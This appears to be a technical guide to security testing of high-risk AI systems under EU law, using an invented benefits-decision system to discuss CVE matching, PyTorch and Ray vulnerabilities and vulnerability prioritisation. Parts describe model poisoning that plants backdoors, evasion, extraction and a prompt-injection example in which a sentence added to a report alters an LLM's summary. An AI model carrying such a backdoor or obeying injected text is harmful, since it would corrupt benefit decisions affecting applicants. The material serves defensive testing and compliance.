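# Security testing of high-risk AI systems during development: known vulnerabilities, static and dynamic analysis, automated tests, and red and blue teams

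## The system under test and what European law requires

Security testing during development is the search for flaws that an attacker could use, at a stage when developers can still change the design. In the European Union, it is changing from good practice to a legal duty for some artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest product requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that decide who receives public benefits. Most of these requirements apply to the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer.

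The Act specifies the result a provider must achieve but leaves the methods largely open. Providers can find methods in the sixteen *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, publishes with the country's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. The guides came out of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies practise complying with the rules before they apply.

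### A benefits system in six layers

The guides use the same few invented high-risk systems as examples. One system, described in the guide of worked examples by AESIA (2025), predicts a household's risk of social exclusion, decides whether the household gets aid, and sets the amount. Its training data are past decisions, with income, education, occupation and area for each case, plus written reports. In service, it uses the application, reports from bodies such as social services or primary care, and possibly records from the tax authority and the land registry. In the cybersecurity guide by AESIA (2025), the system's provider is a small company, the training set covers ten years of anonymised decisions, and the deployers are public administrations, including local authorities, that can install the system on their own machines.

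AESIA's case does not specify the technology, but a security test needs a specific system to examine. The details below are illustrative additions to the case. Applicants submit a structured form and a PDF. A Python service reads both and uses PyTorch 2.5.1, an open-source library for neural networks, to load a trained model from a file. Local authorities run the service in containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs, so the same copy runs on any suitable server.

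An attacker can target several layers of this system. The application code is the Python that the provider's developers wrote to receive the form, open the PDF, pass values to the model and record the decision. Much of what that code relies on is third-party libraries, including PyTorch, the PDF reader and the web framework. Most of these depend on further libraries, and a flaw in any of them can become a flaw in the benefits system. The model file holds the trained model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and, in some formats, code that runs when the file is loaded. The training data are not needed to run the service, but someone who altered the old decisions in them before training may have altered the system's new decisions too. The serving infrastructure consists of the containers, servers, network and user accounts at each local authority, and most of it is outside the provider's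 control after delivery.

The remaining layer is the model's learned behaviour, meaning what the trained model does with a given input. It differs from the other layers because no developer wrote it, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. An attacker can get a wrong answer from the model even when every other layer works correctly.

AESIA's cybersecurity guide distinguishes only between defects in the model and defects in its integration with the surrounding software. Dividing the system into finer layers is useful because most testing tools work on only one or two.

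### Attacks on the model

Ordinary attacks on code, libraries and servers threaten an AI system as they threaten any other software. Four further kinds go after the model:

- In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself during an update, so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.
- In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the finished model gives a wrong answer; the altered input is an adversarial example.
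- In an extraction attack, the attacker puts queries to the model and uses the answers to copy it or to train a similar one.
- In an attack that infers training data, the attacker works out from the model's answers something about the records it learned from, such as whether a particular person was among them.

All four apply to the benefits case. Poisoning could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. For example, a certain pattern in an application could always lead to a grant. An attacker who copied the model through an extraction attack could practise evasion in private before trying it on the real service.

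According to AESIA, the provider singles out two risks. The first is that an applicant could obtain aid through a maliciously crafted pattern of inputs. To counter this, the provider trains the model on adversarial examples and removes noise from the input. The second is membership inference, which means testing whether a given person's record was in the training set. The provider considers this risk relevant even though the records are anonymised, and addresses it with differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that no single record leaves a recognisable trace.

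Poisoning happens mostly during development and training. The other three attacks normally come later, once the model is answering real queries, but according to AESIA's guide, defences against them belong in design and training. A provider therefore has to run these attacks before release to find out whether the defences work.

The guide's own list adds side-channel attacks (reading secrets from power consumption or response times), compromised components from suppliers, and denial of service, and it warns readers not to treat the list as complete. The English edition mistranslates inversion attacks, which recover information about training data, as "investment attacks", which matters when searching the text.

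### What Articles 15 and 17 ask of a provider

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. How strict this requirement is depends largely on what counts as "appropriate", and the paragraph sets no numerical threshold.

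Article 15(5), which covers security, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in a specific product that an attacker can exploit, while a weakness is the type of mistake behind it. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must also include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks specific to AI. The paragraph lists these as data poisoning, model poisoning through pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. "Confidentiality attacks" seems to cover the inference of training data and probably extraction too, though the paragraph does not specify this.

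Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which means written policies, procedures and instructions for building the product. Under Article 17(1)(c), these must include the techniques and systematic actions that the provider uses for development, quality control and quality assurance. Article 17(1)(d) adds procedures for examination, testing and validation "before, during and after the development", and how often the provider carries them out.

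Point (d) is the strongest legal basis for security tests during development. A provider that ran only one test, the week before launch, would struggle to show that this met the wording. The provider may choose how often to test but must document the frequency.

Articles 15 and 17 do not name SAST, DAST, penetration tests or red teams, so a provider does not breach either article merely by never running DAST. A clean DAST report does not prove compliance either, because the legal question is whether the system resists attack at a level that fits its risks.

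### The practices on AESIA's list

The names come from guidance. In section 4.3 of its quality management guide, on Article 17(1)(c), AESIA (2025) proposes the following practices for cybersecurity during development, "among others":

- Red and blue teams: a red team attacks the system with permission and a blue team answers for it (in AESIA's example, the blue team builds the model), and while the example aims at learned behaviour, a red team can take on any layer.
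- Automated tests: scripts replay known attacks whenever the developers change the model, which reaches its learned behaviour.
- Continuous SAST, or static application security testing: a tool analyses code without running it, so it reaches the application code.
- Continuous DAST, or dynamic application security testing: a tool sends hostile or malformed requests to the running system and observes what happens, which reaches the application code from outside, along with the exposed parts of the serving infrastructure.
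- Review of known CVE and CWE entries: the provider checks its components against CVE, the public catalogue of published vulnerabilities, and consults CWE, the public catalogue of weakness types, which mainly reaches third-party libraries and, through CWE, the application code.
- Penetration tests: testers make an authorised attempt to break into a defined target, with generic tests reaching code and infrastructure and AI-specific tests reaching learned behaviour.

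(The guide prints "CVE/VWE", plainly a misprint for CWE.)

The list covers the six layers unevenly. Several items address application code, but none focuses mainly on the training data or the model file. AESIA's cybersecurity guide covers training data with a separate set of controls: version control for data sources, limits on who can change them, and statistical checks for outliers and shifted distributions. It contains much less on model files, mainly advice not to reuse models from the internet without checking and validating them.

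The cybersecurity guide is also imprecise about which tool addresses which threat. It recommends SAST, DAST and AI-oriented penetration tests as the controls against backdoors in a model. Penetration tests may detect some backdoors, but SAST analyses code, so it cannot detect one that poisoning has trained into the weights. The guide's more specific advice is easier to defend. It recommends DAST for testing access to the model, control of input data and the escalation of user privileges, and AI-oriented penetration tests for carrying out evasion, inversion and extraction attacks.

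The quality management guide (revision dated 10 December 2025) states that it is not legally binding. It fills a gap until harmonised European standards are available. AESIA also ties the scope of testing to each system's risk and design, so a provider may depart from the list. It would be wise to have a reason ready, though, because an inspector may well start with an official list.

### The amended dates and the rule on size

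AESIA promised to update its guides once the EU amended the AI Act. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect later that month. It postpones the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule.

The AI Act's requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product law, such as medical devices. The benefits system falls under point 5(a) of Annex III. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission gives a similar example of a system that decides whether to grant unemployment benefits in individual cases.

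Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's requirements apply to a high-risk system that was in service before the relevant date only if its design then changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the date of the first unit determines whether a system qualifies for this exemption. If one town hall starts using the benefits system in mid-2027, the provider can go on supplying the same type and model to other authorities after December, so long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

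The amendment also rewrites Article 17(2). The older wording, which appears in AESIA's December 2025 text, requires a quality management system to be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation. The new version specifically mentions small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, and "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown that category. It still obliges every provider to maintain the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance. The small company behind the benefits system can therefore run a leaner process, for example with one person in several roles, but it cannot use its size to justify a system that is easier to break into.

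None of this adds SAST or DAST to Articles 15 and 17. Recital 13 of the regulation mentions red-teaming, but only to clarify that a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material still allows testing of whether a system complies with the ban.

### The Cyber Resilience Act as a second route

The new Article 42(3) gives providers another way to show that a high-risk AI system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The system counts as meeting them if it falls within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. The rule in Article 42(3) predates the amendment, and legislators copied it into the AI Act to make it more visible, according to Recital 19 of the 2026 regulation.

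Article 12(1) sets three conditions. The product must meet the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, and the manufacturer's processes must meet those in Part II. The manufacturer's formal declaration of conformity must also demonstrate that the product achieves the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of this last condition, a provider cannot just patch its libraries and ignore adversarial examples. Under Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for such a product should likewise cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The rule does not cover accuracy and robustness, the other two subjects of Article 15.

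Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act is more concrete about testing than the AI Act. Three of the annex's requirements relate directly to AESIA's list.

Manufacturers must draw up a component inventory, or software bill of materials (SBOM), in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the top-level dependencies. In the benefits system, those are PyTorch and the PDF reader, and the libraries they depend on could be left out. An inventory that meets the legal minimum may therefore omit the component that has the flaw.

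Manufacturers must also apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. Annex I does not specify how often to test or which methods to use, so it does not mention SAST, DAST or red teams either.

Finally, if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. A published flaw in a function that the benefits system never calls might fall outside that definition, but the provider would need to show this.

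These requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's date for Annex III systems. The duty to report has been in force since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to the national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fuller details are due within 72 hours, and a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

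Whether a provider can use this route depends on how it delivers the system. The benefits system looks like a product within the Act's scope because a company sells the software to local authorities, which run it themselves. If the company instead hosted it and sold access as a cloud service, recital 12 points to a different law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, and the route through Article 42(3) might well be unavailable. According to recital 16, a regional government that built the system solely for its own use would not be placing a product on the market. It would still be a provider under the AI Act and would have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

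## Checking components against published vulnerabilities (CVE)

Researchers have already found and published flaws in some of the third-party libraries that the benefits system relies on. Component analysis (SCA) automatically compares a system's component inventory with catalogues of known vulnerabilities. It probably takes the least effort of the practices on AESIA's list, because others have already found the flaws. But a tool can report a flaw only if the catalogue has an entry for it and the tool matches that entry to the right component, and in 2026 neither can be safely assumed.

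### What a CVE entry contains

An identifier such as CVE-2025-32434 is just a year and a serial number. The CVE programme authorises organisations to issue identifiers, mostly for their own products or for a particular field. Microsoft, Oracle, GitHub and the security firm VulnCheck issue them, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the programme, also issues some.

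A CVE entry contains a short description, the affected products and versions, links to further reading and, often, a severity score and a CWE weakness type. Some issuers fill in every field, but others enter "n/a" for the product name, and programs can't work around that gap as a human reader can. Several databases therefore supplement these entries.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) belongs to NIST, the US standards institute. It copies new CVE records within about an hour, and analysts then add severity scores and affected versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The NVD identifies a product by a CPE name, a formal code made up of vendor, product and version.

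OSV, which Google maintains, covers open-source software. Its entries can identify packages by the names developers use to install them, and can point to the exact code change that fixed the flaw. OSV also collects advisories from other sources and links the ones that describe the same flaw.

The European Union Vulnerability Database opened in May 2025. ENISA runs it under Directive (EU) 2022/2555, and it combines CVE records with notices from vendors and national response teams. Each flaw gets a European identifier in addition to its CVE number. Because much of the database's content comes from CVE records, a match between its entry and the CVE record does not independently confirm the information.

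People who use these databases daily tend to be dissatisfied with them. In *VDB Woes*, the security blogger jericho (2026) names slow additions, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common complaints. These problems arise because analysis takes time, teams are small, and new entries keep arriving.

### From inventory to decision

The first step is to inventory the system's components, which has to cover indirect dependencies as well as the libraries the developers chose. Installing PyTorch, for example, also installs Jinja2, a tool for filling in text templates. The container adds the operating-system packages from its base image. PyTorch's usual Linux version also needs Nvidia's libraries for running calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). These libraries are in the container, but they rely on a GPU driver installed on each local authority's own machine, where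 the provider cannot see its version.

A tool that generates the inventory from the finished container will catch more of this than one that reads the developers' list. Every authority runs the same containers, so one inventory covers them all, except for the driver and the machine underneath. An inventory can still miss code that a library's developers copied from another project, because the copy has no package label. The company also needs a second inventory for the machines on which it trains the model, because an attacker who gets into them can change what customers receive.

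Next, the tool converts names and versions into the databases' format and compares each version with the affected ranges, such as "everything before 2.6.0". This step causes a good deal of trouble, although it sounds simple.

A match means that the system contains the flawed version, but not necessarily that an attacker can reach the flaw. Somebody has to check whether the system calls the flawed function and whether data from outside can get to it. Tools can trace calls through the code automatically, but Python programs often determine which function to call only while running, so a tool that finds no path may have missed one.

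If the flaw is reachable, the company upgrades the component, removes it or blocks the path to it. If it is not reachable, the company records why. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a standard format for such records, in which a supplier can declare a product "not affected" and give the reason. This record can also serve as evidence under the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities.

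AESIA suggests two free tools for the matching, both from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Dependency-Check identifies the products that a project's files belong to and looks them up, mainly in the NVD. Dependency-Track stores an inventory made by another tool and repeats the comparison as new vulnerability entries appear, so it can alert the company to a problem in a version it shipped months ago. AESIA also wants providers to plan the removal of obsolete components, since there may be nobody left to write a fix for them.

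### The PyTorch option that developers believed safe

The benefits service runs PyTorch 2.5.1 and loads its model with `torch.load`. PyTorch's usual file format can hold both numbers and instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Those instructions can call other functions, so a malicious file can run code on the machine that opens it. To prevent this, PyTorch added the option `weights_only=True`, which restricts loading to weights and a short list of harmless types. The project's documentation treated this option as safe, so developers turned it on.

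It was not safe, because a file could still run code with the option on, as the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed, according to the advisory text in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected and version 2.6.0 as the fix. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 on the current version of the CVSS scale and 9.8 on the previous version, both of which count as critical.

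Suppose the company uses a code rule that flags any call to `torch.load` without `weights_only=True`. The benefits service sets this option, as the documentation recommended, so its code passes. The rule works as intended, but the flaw is in the underlying library, and the only sign of it is the version number, which the rule doesn't check. Component analysis checks the version and reports a match with a published vulnerability.

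PyTorch 2.6.0 came out in late January 2025, but the CVE entry was not published until 18 April. For those eleven weeks, a component check of the benefits system would have missed this vulnerability, although anyone who compared the two versions of PyTorch could in principle have worked out what had changed. Such comparisons are getting easier. Analysts at Google think that attackers may be using AI to study patches and the differences between versions, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

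The benefits system calls the vulnerable function every time it starts, but the form and PDF that applicants upload are not passed to `torch.load`. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would have to replace the model file, for example in the company's storage or on a server at a local authority, or persuade a developer to try out a model from the internet. That makes the flaw less urgent than its score of 9.3 suggests, but a note saying "not affected" would be hard to defend.

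The company should upgrade to PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, which fixes a second flaw in the same option. This flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026 and lets a crafted model file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. Teams that had upgraded to 2.6.0 were vulnerable again, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists that Linux distribution's PyTorch 2.6.0 package as vulnerable too. The company should also check for newer CVE entries before choosing a version.

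It should also repeat its accuracy tests afterwards, because a new version of a numerical library can slightly change a model's outputs. That may turn a grant into a refusal for a household close to the threshold.

### Where matching breaks

This flaw is among the most prominent in AI libraries, yet its records show several ways a tool could miss it.

The first problem is that the same component goes by different names. Python developers install PyTorch as `torch`, but the CPE name in OSV's record is `linuxfoundation:pytorch`, after the foundation that hosts the project. GitLab's advisory database lists the flaw under both "torch" and "pytorch", presumably so that a search for either finds it. The OSV record under the CVE number lists a code repository but no Python package, so a tool that searches by package has to find the flaw through a linked record, PYSEC-2025-41, from the Python community's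 database.

Version numbers can also cause tools to miss vulnerabilities. Builds of PyTorch for a particular GPU library can have a suffix, as in `2.5.1+cu124`. A tool that only sorts version strings may place this build above 2.5.1 and so exclude it from the range "2.5.1 and prior". A range that ends with "fixed in 2.6.0" avoids this mistake, but some tools may then treat the test releases of 2.6.0 as fixed because their numbers begin with 2.6.0. OSV lists those releases as affected.

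Linux distributions often repair an old version of a package without changing its main version number, so a tool can report a flaw that the distribution has already fixed. For packages in the container's base image, the distribution's own security data are usually a better guide than the upstream range of affected versions.

A false match takes somebody an hour to rule out, but a missed match can go unnoticed because it looks exactly like a clean result. To guard against missed matches, a provider can plant a component with a well-known flaw in a test copy of the system and see whether the tool reports it.

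### NIST's decision of April 2026

Tools that match by CPE name depend on someone supplying that name. For years, NIST supplied most of these names and tried to analyse every CVE entry, but it abandoned that goal on 15 April 2026.

NIST (2026) attributed the decision to the volume of submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST's analysts fell behind even though they enriched (added scores and product data to) nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

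NIST now prioritizes three groups of vulnerabilities for analysis, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* (2026). The first group, which NIST aims to process within one day, contains the vulnerabilities that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as exploited. The other two are vulnerabilities in software that US federal agencies use, and in software that counts as critical under a 2021 presidential order. All other vulnerabilities still appear in the NVD, but without a date for analysis. Users can request analysis of a particular entry by email.

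NIST also moved its backlog of entries from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) puts the backlog at about 29,000.

Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department's inspector general found considerable mismanagement, which added to the problems caused by volume. The analysts' contract lapsed in February 2024, even though NIST had known for two years that it would need a new contractor. NIST then lacked adequate staff until late November. The backlog grew from around 13,000 entries to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. Analysts spent much of their time calculating severity scores, although nearly 80% of submissions already included one. CISA had started a similar programme, Vulnrichment, and the two agencies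 were often paying the same contractor to do the same work on the same flaws.

NIST no longer routinely adds a second score when the issuer has supplied one, which probably matters little to users. The missing product data matter more, because a tool that relies on CPE names has nothing to match if neither the issuer nor CISA has named the product in machine-readable form. In the benefits system, PyTorch entries will probably still get product data, since it is hard to imagine that no federal agency uses PyTorch, but entries for the PDF reader might not. A provider that uses Dependency-Check alone should add a source that matches by package name, such as OSV.

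NIST may make more changes. On 12 August 2026 it published 30 questions about how to modernise the database and use AI and automation in it, with answers due by 13 October. The request did not change the April rules.

### Ray and the disputed entry

A CVE entry with a near-maximum score can also fail to lead to a warning. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training, over many machines. In late 2023, researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray to Anyscale, which maintains it. Anyscale fixed four in version 2.8.1 and rejected the fifth, CVE-2023-48022.

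Anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard over the network could run code on Ray without logging in. Anyscale called the missing login a "long-standing design decision", as quoted in TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*. It held that users had to keep Ray inside a closed network, as the documentation told them. The CVE entry is therefore tagged "disputed", which the CVE programme uses to record a disagreement without ruling on who is right.

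Attackers broke into thousands of Ray servers, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. The first signs date from 5 September 2023, nearly three months before the CVE entry was published. Many of the intruders installed cryptocurrency miners. But the servers also held database passwords, tokens for replacing models in public repositories, and training jobs in progress, so an intruder could have altered a model before anyone tested it.

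Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed entries and that OSV did not have this one. Oligo sells software that monitors running systems, so it has an interest in showing that scanners fail, but MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) makes the claim plausible. MITRE issued the record with vendor, product and version all listed as "n/a". CISA later added the product name, but listed only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A tool that matches only the listed versions would not flag version 2.7, which also had no login.

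OSV now has an entry for the flaw, and since version 2.52.0 Ray users can turn on token authentication. These changes did not end the attacks. Oligo's researchers detected a new campaign in November 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, though not necessarily compromised, up from a few thousand when the researchers first looked.

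Anyscale had a fair point that Ray is meant to run code. But its defence holds only if the dashboard is unreachable from outside, which a component scanner cannot check. If the benefits company trained its model with Ray, it should set its tools to show disputed entries. It should also test whether the dashboard can be reached from outside, even after upgrading, because the login is optional.

### A hundred thousand entries in one year

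*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of CVE entries for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November by VulnCheck's count, which stood at 100,222 that afternoon, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU's figure for all of 2025 is 48,150. In June, FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, still expected about 66,000 for all of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The NVD gained nearly 17,500 entries in October, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).

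Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI, but far fewer flaws have been explicitly credited to it. VulnCheck counted 1,061 in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Google counted 5,045 disclosures of all kinds in January alone, so the flaws credited to AI can be only a few per cent of the half-year's total. Glasswing, the programme in which Anthropic lets partner organisations search for flaws with its models, accounted for 442 entries by 9 November, or about 0.5% of the year's total.

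These figures are compatible. A researcher who finds a flaw with an AI tool need not mention the tool in the CVE entry, so the count of flaws credited to AI is a minimum. Many findings also never become entries. By the middle of the year, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Glasswing, of which 126 had led to published CVEs. But part of the growth has nothing to do with AI, because GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding old flaws to the catalogue and there is more software. Bressers is probably right about the direction, but nobody has a good figure for AI's share of the growth.

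For a provider, the more useful number is the share of flaws that attackers exploit, which VulnCheck puts at about 1.4% and finds stable. The rate is almost the same for flaws credited to AI, with 14 exploited out of 1,061. But because the total number of flaws has doubled, a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws. Attackers are also getting quicker. The median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Clubic reports that the first attempt to exploit one flaw in a refrigeration controller came after an hour and forty minutes.

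A component check done before launch is therefore soon out of date. The benefits system can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday even if nobody has changed it. The check has to run on every build, and daily on every version that a local authority still uses.

### Which flaw to fix first

A small company cannot investigate every match at once, so it needs to decide which to investigate first. Four aids for this are in common use, and they measure different things.

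CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score combines how an attacker reaches the flaw (over a network or only locally, with or without an account, with or without help from a user) and how much damage the attack can do. It describes the flaw in general, not in a particular system. The 9.3 for PyTorch assumes an attack over the network with no user action, but in the benefits system, somebody first has to put a malicious model file in place.

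The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. FIRST publishes the scores and updates them daily. Docker Scout lists an EPSS score of 0.00225, or about 0.2%, for the PyTorch flaw. That is higher than the scores of only 45% of all entries, although the flaw is critical by the other measure.

Because EPSS scores are probabilities, a provider can combine them. Take three entries with scores of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01. If they are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is one minus the chance that they exploit none:

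1 − (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.53, or about 53%.

Fixing the first entry brings this down to about 6%. Fixing the other two and leaving the first brings it down only to 50%.

Independence is doubtful, however. Attackers who have learned to exploit one flaw in a framework tend to try its other flaws, and one attack tool may cover several. The estimates also come from a single statistical model, so an error in one may well recur in the others. Assuming independence makes little difference for these three entries, since the true figure must lie between 50% (if the rarer events happen only together with the first) and 56% (if no two ever happen together). It matters much more for a hundred entries at 1% each, where independence gives 63% and complete overlap gives 1%.

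The 53% is also the chance of exploitation anywhere in the world. The chance that someone breaks into the benefits system may be far lower, or higher if someone has a reason to target it.

The third aid, CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), lists flaws that attackers have already used, so it does not rely on estimates. CISA confirmed 283 such flaws in 2026 up to November, about three for every thousand reported, by NDTV's count. VulnCheck keeps a broader list and added 1,363 in roughly the same period, so a flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence of safety. Flaws on CISA's list should be fixed, but organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, according to Verizon figures that CISA officials cite in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

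Severity alone is a poor filter. *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that cut 3,983 scanner findings to 82. The system drops every finding with a CVSS score under 7.0 and shows the list of exploited vulnerabilities only as extra information, so it would drop a flaw with a score of 6.5 even if attackers were already using it.

The system also predicts missing CVSS attributes with 89.3% accuracy, which is useful now that NIST does less of this work. A full score needs eight attributes, so if that figure is an average per attribute and the errors are independent, all eight would be right only about 40% of the time. The errors probably cluster, which would make the real figure higher, but someone still needs to check a predicted score before using it to postpone a fix.

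SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a decision tree. The user answers a few questions in turn and arrives at an action, such as "fix now" or "fix at the next update". CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions for many CVE entries: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The organisation that runs the software has to add facts about its own deployment, such as whether the system faces the internet.

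US federal agencies now have to work in much the same way. In June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines based on public exposure, known exploitation, automation and degree of control (CISA, 2026). The deadlines are three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). The three-day deadline applies, for example, to an exploited flaw on a public system if the attack can run automatically or gives full control. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities had the three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

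The directive does not bind a Spanish company, but the company can use the decision tree for free. For the second PyTorch flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes CISA's answers: no exploitation, an attack that cannot be automated, and total control for a successful attacker. Based on those answers, the benefits company could wait to upgrade until its next planned release, after the accuracy tests, and record its reason for waiting.

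It should first check when CISA gave each answer. CISA gave those answers on 30 January 2026, within days of publication, when attackers had had little time to act. In Ray's case, CISA recorded "proof of concept" on 29 March 2024, meaning that a demonstration existed but no attacks were known. Attackers had by then been inside Ray servers for more than six months, and the answer was still there when MITRE updated the record in December 2025.

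## Weakness types (CWE) and model flaws without a CVE entry

CVE-2025-32434 identifies a flaw in particular versions of PyTorch. CWE, which MITRE also runs, describes the mistake behind it in terms that apply to any product. The mistake is classified as CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, in which a program rebuilds objects from a file or message without first making sure that they are safe.

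Upgrading PyTorch removes the vulnerability, but new code can reintroduce the weakness. For example, a developer at the benefits company might write a feature that saves half-finished applications in `pickle`, Python's own format for stored objects, and later reads them back from the applicant's browser. No CVE entry will cover it, because nobody outside the company has seen that code.

Components cannot be checked against CWE, though people often speak of doing so, because CWE lists no products or versions to match against a component inventory. Its entries cite some CVEs, but only as examples. AESIA's item on known CVE and CWE entries is best read as two tasks: matching the components against CVE, and using CWE to classify whatever the tests find.

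### One set of labels for every test

Suppose static analysis flags a line that loads a model file from a shared folder, component analysis reports the PyTorch flaw, and a penetration tester runs code on a test server by swapping the model file. If all three findings are labelled CWE-502, it is easy to see that they have a common cause, even though they might otherwise go to three people as separate problems. The company can then make the service refuse any model file without the company's signature. This removes most of the risk in all three cases, though PyTorch still needs to be upgraded.

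CWE labels also help a team choose static analysis rules. Tools commonly tag their rules with CWE numbers, so the team can turn on the rules for weaknesses that keep appearing in its own tests and see which of those weaknesses have no rule.

This works only if the labels are specific. CWE arranges weaknesses in levels, from very abstract "pillars" through "classes" and "bases" down to "variants", which usually concern one language or technology. Command injection (CWE-77) is a class, and injection into operating-system commands (CWE-78) is a base. MITRE prefers labels at the base level or below, and warns against labelling a flaw by its effect. A developer can't tell from the label "denial of service" what to fix.

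The April 2026 release of MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* is a ready-made shortlist of 17 weaknesses, 13 of which are just as common in software without AI. Several could easily occur in the benefits system. For example, an applicant's file name could make the service write outside its own folder (CWE-22), or a clerk in one town could open another town's cases because the code never checks the clerk's permissions (CWE-862).

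### The four entries written for AI

CWE-1039, which dates from 2018, covers adversarial examples and is the only one of the four that fits the benefits system as it stands. The countermeasures in MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* include giving less detailed output so that attackers learn less from each query, passing a case to a person when the model is unsure, and adversarial training, which the company already does. To make the output less detailed, a local authority could, for example, withhold the model's score from applicants, but it still has to be able to explain its decisions. MITRE wants analysts to use this label only after careful review, because it is broad and has no more specific entries beneath it.

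The other three entries concern generative AI. The benefits system does not use any, so this example assumes that the company adds a large language model (LLM) to summarise reports from social services for the official who reviews a case.

CWE-1427 would then apply if the company built its prompts so that the LLM could not distinguish the report from the developer's instructions. Someone could change the summary by adding a sentence to a report, which is a prompt injection attack. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* gives two worked examples of a fix. In one, the program accepts only input that matches a rigid pattern, a CWE number. This works well for catalogue numbers but cannot work for a social worker's report, because the report is free text.

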